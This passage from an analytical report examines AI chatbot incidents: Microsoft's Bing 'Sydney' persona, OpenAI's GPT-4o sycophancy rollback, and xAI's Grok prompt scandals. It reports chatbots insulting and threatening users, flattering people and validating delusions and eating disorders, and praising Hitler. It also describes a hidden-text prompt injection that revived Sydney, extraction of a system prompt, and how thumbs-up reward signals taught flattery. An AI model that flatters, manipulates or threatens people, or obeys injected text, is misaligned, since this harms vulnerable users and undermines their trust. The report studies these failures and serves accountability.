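Mirroring does not fully explain Roose's conversation. He had not been flirting, and the chatbot's declarations of love continued after he tried to change the subject. A commentary in the AI Incident Database compares the exchange to improvised theatre, in which each actor accepts the other's premise and builds on it. Roose introduced the idea of a hidden self with forbidden desires, and the chatbot extended the story. Microsoft's hidden instructions had already given the chatbot a secret name and confidential rules. On this reading, Roose and Microsoft both contributed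 to the chatbot's behaviour, and the model did what its makers had trained it to do.

Microsoft's third point was that it had not foreseen everything that happened. The 15 February post said that people were using chat for "social entertainment", which the company "didn't fully envision", and presented this as a welcome sign that the product had found a new market. By 21 February the company was attributing the limits to "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find. Scott went further, telling Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, made the same defence when he told Axios that a company has to release a product and test it with people, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

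This defence makes failing to foresee faults part of the method. If the public preview exists to find faults, each fault shows that the preview is working, and nobody has to apologise. None of the three posts contains an apology. Peter Lee had at least apologised for Tay in 2016 and taken responsibility for failing to predict the abuse. Microsoft had since had seven years to learn from that failure. Scott said on a podcast in February 2023 that Tay had been a catalyst for the company's work on avoiding similar mistakes (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*).

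The cap on session length fit Microsoft's explanation that long chats confused the model, but that explanation does not account for Bing's refusals to discuss its name and feelings. If length had been the whole problem, Bing could have safely discussed both for five turns. Microsoft may simply have added an easy precaution, but its choice of topics suggests that it thought the persona was part of the problem.

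The posts leave out how the companies had trained the model. Later accounts conflict on whether the version in Bing had been trained with reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its replies. If it had received too little of this training, the confusion and the mirroring would have resulted from a choice OpenAI and Microsoft made before anyone used the chatbot.

### An "old codename" in current use

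On 14 February a Microsoft spokesperson, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine. She told The Verge (*These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*) that Sydney was the internal code name for "a chat experience we were exploring previously". She said Microsoft was phasing out the name, though it might still appear occasionally.

In a second statement about nine days later, Microsoft now described Sydney as "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The version sent to Gizmodo and Futurism said only that testing had begun "more than a year ago". Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, treated the statement as a confession.

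Microsoft was still using the old name Sydney in the version of Bing Chat that testers had. The leaked prompt began, "Sydney is the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search." Microsoft included the name in the model's instructions at the start of every conversation and told the model to keep it secret. The model may also have learned the name during training, in which case deleting it from the prompt would not have been enough.

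The phrase "earlier models" is harder to judge, because the name Sydney covered several systems. Warren traced their history for The Verge in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot 'Sydney' for years*. According to MobileSyrup's summary of the report, Microsoft's first chatbots for Bing used its own, weaker techniques, and early versions of Sydney had much less personality until late 2022. OpenAI had shared its new GPT model with Microsoft in summer 2022. A reader of Roulston's statement would naturally picture the modest chatbot of 2020, but the Sydney of late 2022 was much more like the new Bing.

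### The complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". It had turned hostile after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) highlights another reply, "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

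A second forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the users were talking about and asked whether this was a Bing issue. Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, drew attention to the thread in February. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that he had first suspected a hoax. Mollman could not independently confirm the replies, but their November date is strong evidence that they are real, because a hoaxer would have had to guess both the codename and a style of insult that became famous three months later.

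Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. Matsakis was willing to excuse executives for overlooking a few forum posts. She was otherwise more critical, because Tay and later chatbots had already shown that users could provoke chatbots into misbehaving, and because Microsoft had not initially disclosed the Indian tests.

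In June 2024, Roose (2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board that the two companies shared. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article was published, he reversed himself and said that Bing had run a small test in which some results came from "an early version" of what later became GPT-4, and that the board had reviewed it only afterwards. The NZ Herald printed the article's first version, which contains only the denial.

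Shaw's correction makes "earlier models" look evasive. The phrase was accurate, since an early version of GPT-4 is an earlier model, but it implied a separation between Sydney and the new Bing that did not exist by late 2022. It is still unclear which model insulted Gupta, because Shaw described the test as small and did not mention the complaint.

The claim that Microsoft could not have foreseen the trouble is harder to defend. Scott may have been right that a laboratory would not have revealed it, but Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the laboratory, and at least one user had reported the fault in writing. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about launching a chatbot on OpenAI's unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test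 market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, adds that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test too. But if Kokotajlo's account is right, OpenAI shares the blame, because it sat on a board that knew about the strange behaviour and let the launch go ahead.

### What Microsoft retired

Gizmodo's headline had Microsoft killing Bing's alter ego. What the company changed was more limited.

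| Part of the chatbot | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Name | Microsoft said it was phasing out "Sydney", and Bing stopped discussing it |
| System prompt | Microsoft revised it, adding forbidden subjects and an instruction to end arguments |
| Version | Microsoft updated the service several times, but announced no rollback |
| Model | Microsoft announced no replacement, and users could reportedly still reach the original through Bing's creative mode until August 2024 |

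Microsoft (2023), a document on responsible AI published that April, calls the system prompt a "metaprompt" and describes it as a program that guides the system's behaviour. Microsoft had changed this guidance and the length of sessions, and had retired the name Sydney, but the model could still have whatever tendencies it had acquired in training. Outsiders could not tell how much the updates had changed the model itself, because the company did not publish what each one contained.

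### The injured party

Journalists cast Microsoft and the chatbot in different roles. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) explained the proposed limits in its headline by describing the bot like an overworked employee that "gets emotional if it works for too long". The headline of Tangermann's Futurism article, *Microsoft Has "Lobotomized" Its Rebellious Bing AI*, presented Microsoft as a surgeon and the chatbot as its patient. Gizmodo wrote a mock obituary.

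Some users also treated Sydney as a victim and blamed Microsoft for restricting it, with varying degrees of seriousness. "Please give us a sign that you're still there, Sydney. We miss you," one wrote on Reddit. Another commented that "of course MS lobotomized her". Others posted the hashtag #FreeSydney, and a few argued that Sydney was sentient. Users mourned GPT-4o in a similar way in 2025.

Many complaints about the "lobotomy" concerned the loss of a useful tool, not Sydney's welfare. Tangermann quotes a programmer who could no longer work through complex coding problems and a Reddit user who found the answers too short. Jacob Aron, an editor at New Scientist, tweeted that Microsoft had restricted Bing "to the point of being useless". They would presumably have objected just as much if the chatbot had never had a name. The metaphor also exaggerates, since a lobotomy damages the brain,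 whereas the measures Microsoft announced shortened conversations.

Others blamed Microsoft for the launch. In WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said it was "not a responsible way to release a product" that would interact with so many people. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* questioned the company's ethics in releasing Bing Chat so early. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica objected to the persona itself. He called it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had feelings, in a tweet he later deleted but which Willison (2024) preserved in *Notes from Bing Chat*. If Edwards was right, Microsoft's design created the sympathy for Sydney.

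Roose wrote that the chatbot was not ready for human contact, "or maybe we humans are not ready for it". He thought its replies might have come from science fiction in the training text or from his own questions, and that people might never know the cause.

This evidence is anecdotal. It consists of striking headlines, comments from a few experts and posts that journalists chose to quote, so it can't yield percentages like those that Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues calculated for Tay. It does show that Sydney's sympathisers cast it as the victim of Microsoft, whereas many stories had cast Tay as the victim of Twitter users.

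### Sydney's reappearances

People soon found ways around the restrictions. Cristiano Giardina built a website called "Bring Sydney Back", which hid a message in an invisible font colour. When Bing read the page, the hidden text overrode the system prompt and the chatbot answered as Sydney. The model could evidently still produce the persona after Microsoft stopped using the name in public.

In February 2024, three months after Bing Chat became Copilot, users circulated prompts that led it to threaten people and encourage suicide. Many recognised the style and announced that Sydney had returned. Microsoft replied that people had deliberately tried to bypass its safety filters, and that this was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". A year earlier, it had attributed the chatbot's behaviour to confusion and called users' feedback helpful. Now it blamed users,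 much as it had over Tay, but with better reason, since they had written the prompts to provoke such replies. Their intent explains why ordinary users did not see the threats, but not why the model could produce them or why the filters let through messages about suicide.

On 6 August 2024 Microsoft removed the switch for creative mode, which was reportedly the last public route to the original model. By then people could reproduce Sydney without Microsoft. Four days earlier a Twitter user called xlr8harder had shown that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant, could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Kevin Roose. Meta had no part in Bing Chat, so the model probably learned the imitation from its training text. By 2024 the web was full of transcripts and articles about Sydney, including Roose's own.

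Roose investigated why chatbots seemed to dislike him and published an article assuring them that he meant them no harm. One imitation can't show how often a model would produce Sydney unprompted. But it does mean that other developers' models could still imitate Sydney even if a company deleted every copy of the model behind Bing Chat.

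## April and May 2025: OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o and faults its own testing

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By the weekend users were posting screenshots of ChatGPT calling bad ideas brilliant and encouraging people who described delusions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday, began a rollback on Monday and published two post-mortems within the week. In the first, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the update for relying too heavily on short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it also blamed its tests and its decision to launch after some of its own testers had said that something felt off. The rollback restored a March version that was also prone to flattery.

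### Praise for everyone

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company promised better "vibes" and more intuition about what users needed. It gave no new benchmark results, because such improvements were hard to measure.

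Much of what users posted was funny. ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. It called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius, in a reply that Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted at length, and suggested investing $30,000. When another user complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, it answered that noticing this showed unusual self-awareness, an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

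Other replies could have hurt someone. Taipei Times (2025) reported that when one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who they said were sending radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "Seriously, good for you for standing up for yourself." When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT provided them. Fortune described a screenshot in which ChatGPT encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet".

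Some of these users were testing the chatbot with invented stories. Microsoft had pointed to provocation by users after both Tay and Sydney, but OpenAI did not. It would have been a poor defence, because a person in a real crisis could have typed the same messages.

Altman soon conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April as a temporary fix. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) includes the old and new prompts, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The old prompt included the line, "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

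### How a reward can teach flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply by combining several reward signals. The company lists whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But people may click thumbs-up for a compliment as well as for a correct answer, so the signal can favour agreeable replies.

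Adding such a signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a user asks about the soggy cereal cafe and the model drafts an honest reply and a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest reply higher, the thumbs signal scores the flattering one higher, and the total score is a weighted average of the two.

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 25% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
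|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest reply at 25% and the flattering one at 50%. This can happen without anyone instructing the model to flatter. The primary signal still rewards honesty, but it has less influence.

OpenAI has not published its actual weights, but its explanation has this form. It believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

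The company called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The two posts also describe the thumbs data differently. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. The 2 May post says that the April update introduced an additional reward signal from this data. Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

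OpenAI did not name the system prompt as a cause in either post, and in the 2 May post it mentioned the prompt only as something it had changed to reduce the damage. But Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". If McLaughlin was right, the company fixed a fault in the prompt but left it out of its account of what went wrong. Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed whether deleting the line about matching the user's vibe was part of the fix, but he chose to believe it was.

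Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft when Sydney appeared, gave an explanation that put more of the responsibility on users. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*, he says that ChatGPT's memory feature was originally going to show people the profiles it had built of them. They objected strongly to remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles stayed hidden and training made the chatbot more flattering. This might explain a general drift towards flattery, but not why ChatGPT became so much worse in one weekend.

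### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. It ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) covering areas such as mathematics, coding and chat quality. It also ran safety tests, and experts talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

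The offline evaluations looked good partly because none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking help to do harm. They were poorly suited to detecting the replies that later caused alarm, because a user who asks for reassurance about a delusion isn't malicious.

Users in the A/B test liked the new version, but OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked. Their approval could confirm that the training had worked, but not that the replies were good for them. A short test would also miss harm that developed over weeks.

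*The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

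HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH "felt off" because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The employees' account conflicts with OpenAI's. In its 2 May post, OpenAI concedes that some testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. If the employees are right, the warning was much more specific than OpenAI admitted. Their account is anonymous, but several people gave it independently of the company's statement, and "validating the user with over-the-top language" is close to a definition of sycophancy.

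OpenAI also had reason to check for sycophancy even without a warning from testers. It had written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

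OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, despite experts' unease. The company's 2 May post calls that decision "the wrong call".

### From a bad update to a bad decision

OpenAI admitted fault in its 29 April post, writing "we fell short" and "we focused too much on short-term feedback". But it described a mistake in designing the update and did not mention the testers who had felt uneasy or the lack of a sycophancy test. A reader could conclude that OpenAI had discovered the problem only after launch.

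Three days later OpenAI moved the blame from the training to the people who had reviewed the results. It admitted that its evaluations were not broad or deep enough, that it should have listened to the testers, and that it had told users too little about the update. It also wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". OpenAI was accepting responsibility for a decision it had made with some of the relevant evidence available. Microsoft had accepted less over Tay, when Peter Lee took responsibility only for failing to foresee an attack.

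Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had run no sycophancy tests. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also praises the disclosure, but calls it astonishing that a warning from expert testers was not enough to block a launch. It proposes giving those testers a veto that stands unless someone persuades them to withdraw it. It also quotes John Pressman, who complained that OpenAI had explained why it should have caught the problem but said too little about how it arose. Outsiders still could not tell whether the cause was a small deployment error or something much worse.

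OpenAI defended itself on one point, writing that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Microsoft had similarly said in 2023 that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for social entertainment.

OpenAI had earlier warnings that its technology might harm users. Around 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told *The New York Times* that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social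 outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the result was reason for caution about a version whose main attraction was that people returned to it more often.

OpenAI does not say in either post who approved the launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but *The New York Times* does not identify him as the person who overruled the testers. OpenAI uses "we" to accept blame as a company, without saying how responsibility was divided among its staff.

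### What the rollback restored

OpenAI said the version it chose to restore had "more balanced" behaviour. Whether the rollback fixed the fault depends on how much that version flattered people.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024. The March version is more likely, because OpenAI said it had returned to the previous version, and *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) lists an update to GPT-4o on 27 March.

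If so, the rollback could not have removed the whole problem. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered GG too. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other executives had also received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

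The flattery in GG also raises a question about the stated cause. If OpenAI added the thumbs signal only in the April update, that signal can't explain flattery in a version from March. It may have made an existing tendency worse, which fits the company's remark that another signal had been limiting sycophancy. Undoing the April changes would then return the flattery to its earlier level without eliminating it.

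The best test would be to ask the April version and the restored one the same questions, many times each. Outsiders had little chance to do this because the April version was available for only a few days. At launch, OpenAI also offered it only in ChatGPT, where researchers could not easily automate thousands of questions as they can through an API. OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday, so a comparison of Saturday's replies with Wednesday's would measure the combined effect of the new prompt and the rollback.

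After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart informally tested ChatGPT by asking whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It entertained the idea metaphorically but said no evidence supported it literally. This is better than encouraging a self-declared prophet, but it is only one answer, and the question resembled an example already in the news.

Adler asked the same question more seriously in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025). He had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could trick users into accepting insecure code. He thought OpenAI should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but he also wondered what such tests would have shown; a company may learn little from a test that measures the wrong kind of flattery.

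Later benchmarks support that worry. *Syco-bench* has four parts that measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, copies the user's position, favours ideas because they are the user's, and plays along with delusions. Scores varied substantially between models on each part, but a model's score on one part generally predicted its scores on the others only weakly.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) examines "social sycophancy", meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. It measures, for example, whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct advice or accepts a questionable assumption. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the test material includes 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 3,777 statements that contain assumptions. GPT-4o had some of the highest rates of social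 sycophancy among the models tested, especially on the requests for advice, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest. An earlier study, which tested whether models give up correct answers under pressure, had ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash as more sycophantic than GPT-4o.

This compares GPT-4o with other models, not with its own April version, so it doesn't measure the effect of the rollback. It does suggest that the model's tendency to please people wasn't limited to that version. *ELEPHANT* also tested a prompt that asked for direct advice, even if critical. The prompt was the most effective remedy for most models, but it raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 0.72 to 0.75. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior at OpenAI, had already said in a Reddit question-and-answer session after the rollback that prompts were too blunt to make a model disagree gracefully, and that the company was relying more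 on training, according to VentureBeat (2025).

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested chatbots through the interface ordinary users see. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, pushed back more and flattered less, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Its mean score for how intensely replies escalated a user's ideas was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so some conversations were much worse than the average. Like *ELEPHANT*, the study did not test the April version, so it can't show how much the rollback helped.

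### Which promises OpenAI kept

The two posts list many remedies, and OpenAI's later documents give some evidence about them. The *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety, announced significant advances in minimising sycophancy. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described new tests, including one for emotional reliance. The *Model Release Notes* list changes to OpenAI's models and to the Model Spec.

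| Promise | Evidence that OpenAI carried it out |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | Probable. OpenAI reported progress on sycophancy in GPT-5 |
| Let problems with behaviour or personality block a launch | Outsiders can't check |
| Sometimes test new versions on volunteers first | The release notes from mid-May 2025 to August 2026 mention no such phase |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Partial |
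| Let users choose among several default personalities | Yes. By late 2025 the choices included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
| Explore wider public input into default behaviour | Yes. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in September 2025 partly in response to it |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight | OpenAI has published no details |

OpenAI has been inconsistent about announcing updates. In early June 2025 it listed the known limitations of a new voice mode in its release notes, such as occasional drops in audio quality. The same week, it rolled back an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, that it had not announced in those notes.

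OpenAI later disclosed more about its changes. Its release notes in January 2026 described a system prompt change that made GPT-5.2 more conversational, and in March they described an update that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". OpenAI had also announced the rollback of the faulty o4-mini update on 6 June 2025, less than a week after its release, because automated monitoring had detected more replies that its content filters flagged. This shows better monitoring after a launch, though OpenAI had promised to stop bad versions before launch.

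OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback. The most important omission, which *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out, is that it never promised to stop using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, argued that it should stop. He said a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may learn to cheat at mathematics, whereas one rewarded for users' approval will learn to manipulate users.

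### A bug, a version or a business

Nobody has coded the news coverage as Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues did for Tay, so the most common explanation is unknown. The explanations imply different changes for OpenAI to make.

Willison called the flattery a "bug in ChatGPT's personality", and Live Science blamed a version of the chatbot in its headline, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Both descriptions suggest a contained fault that OpenAI can fix or withdraw, and they make the rollback look like a sensible end to the matter.

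Researchers were more inclined to blame the way companies train chatbots. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to training. Adler warned that telling a model not to flatter might only teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that people had noticed GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and that a more skilful model might escape notice.

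Others blamed the business. Stokel-Walker, in *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT*, argued that companies such as OpenAI build systems to maximise "retention, engagement and emotional buy-in". A user on OpenAI's forum rejected the company's talk of improving a personality and wrote, "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also thought the episode was much more than a problem of training methods.

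The evidence for a commercial motive is fairly strong. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and HH did well on it. This shows how a company could release a chatbot that endorses delusions without wanting to, because the measure it valued went up. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the chatbot to behave that way.

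Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published on 30 July, made the fullest case against the company. Four former senior technologists at American regulators and the Department of Justice wrote it. They noted that OpenAI had dissolved a major safety team in May 2024, had reportedly cut safety testing time shortly before the April update, and had removed mass manipulation from the risks it assessed before release. They also listed questions the post-mortems left open, including who authorised the launch, what standard the update had to meet, and whether OpenAI had told people they had received potentially harmful replies.

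The cuts to safety work are weaker evidence about this failure. The brief does not show that the departed researchers would have tested for flattery, and employees who still worked at OpenAI did notice it and said so. The brief's criticism of the remedies is better supported, because by the end of July OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

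## 2025: xAI blames an employee, a prompt and a code change for Grok

xAI explained three Grok scandals in 2025 by pointing to the chatbot's instructions. In February it blamed a recent hire for a system prompt that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. In May it blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies about baseball. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, and xAI blamed old instructions that a code change had added by mistake. The company said the language model was not the cause, but Musk partly blamed the model. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the July posts, and it was soon giving its surname as MechaHitler.

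### A recent hire from OpenAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, partly because he thought other companies' chatbots were too left-wing. Grok has an account on X, the social network Musk owns, and replies there to anyone who tags it, so its mistakes are public, as Tay's were.

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Within days users were sharing replies in which it said Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it. VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls then posted screenshots of Grok's system prompt. The prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

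Babuschkin replied on 23 February that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as adding that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin also said Musk was not involved. xAI deleted the line, and when Fortune put the same questions to Grok, its answers again described Musk as amplifying disinformation.

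The change matched the stated cause, but Babuschkin did not explain why one new employee could rewrite the instructions of a live chatbot. He thought "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt and had reported the problem. This left the public to review xAI's changes after their release. By mentioning OpenAI, he also implied that a rival's culture was to blame, although the instruction protected xAI's founder.

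The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

### The "unauthorized modification"

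On 14 May Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had promoted. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes its reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay, which did not mention baseball. Another user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about the killing of white farmers. When users complained, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

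xAI responded the next day. Someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, and the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in wording that IT-Online reproduced. The company said this had violated its policies and values. It did not identify the person, even as vaguely as it had in February. "It's a real mystery who tinkered with Grok," ran the sarcastic line beneath the headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

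The technical part of this explanation is convincing. An instruction to raise one subject would explain why Grok raised it everywhere, and a week after xAI restored the old prompt, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about South Africa. But outsiders could not tell whether the change was unauthorised, because they did not know who made it or what authority that person had.

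On 15 May Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the evidence that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggested that this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which had reportedly instructed Grok to doubt mainstream narratives in general. That wording came from Grok itself, so it is weak evidence.

xAI now promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would prevent employees from altering the prompt without a review, and a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI already had a review process, which the person had circumvented. These promises went well beyond the response in February, since they treated the company's own procedures as part of the problem.

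### Sixteen hours in July

Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for weeks. In June he accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it wrote that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, and he promised to fix it. He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements that xAI would use in training. Many of the replies were false, including one claiming that second-hand smoke does not exist.

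On Friday 4 July Musk announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly." Over the weekend xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

xAI dates the failure itself to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. Polish users noticed first, because it was already Tuesday morning in Poland. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by a careers charity concerned with AI risk, contrasts a neutral reply from the day before with one in which Grok joined in obscene abuse of a Polish politician.

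At about 8 a.m. Pacific time, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in Texas floods. Grok commented on the Jewish surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it recommended Hitler. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and suggested how to break into his home. It took the name MechaHitler from a user's reference to a video game.

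xAI disabled Grok's text replies at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, 16 hours after the code change and seven after the Steinberg posts. For a time the bot could answer only with pictures. In its own account, xAI first observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so the round-the-clock monitoring it had promised in May had missed them overnight.

### The instructions xAI removed and tested

xAI published its post-mortem on 12 July through Grok's account on X and apologised for the "horrific behavior". It traced the fault to code "upstream" of the bot, part of the scaffolding that assembles the text the model receives. An update had caused this code to append a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had stopped using.

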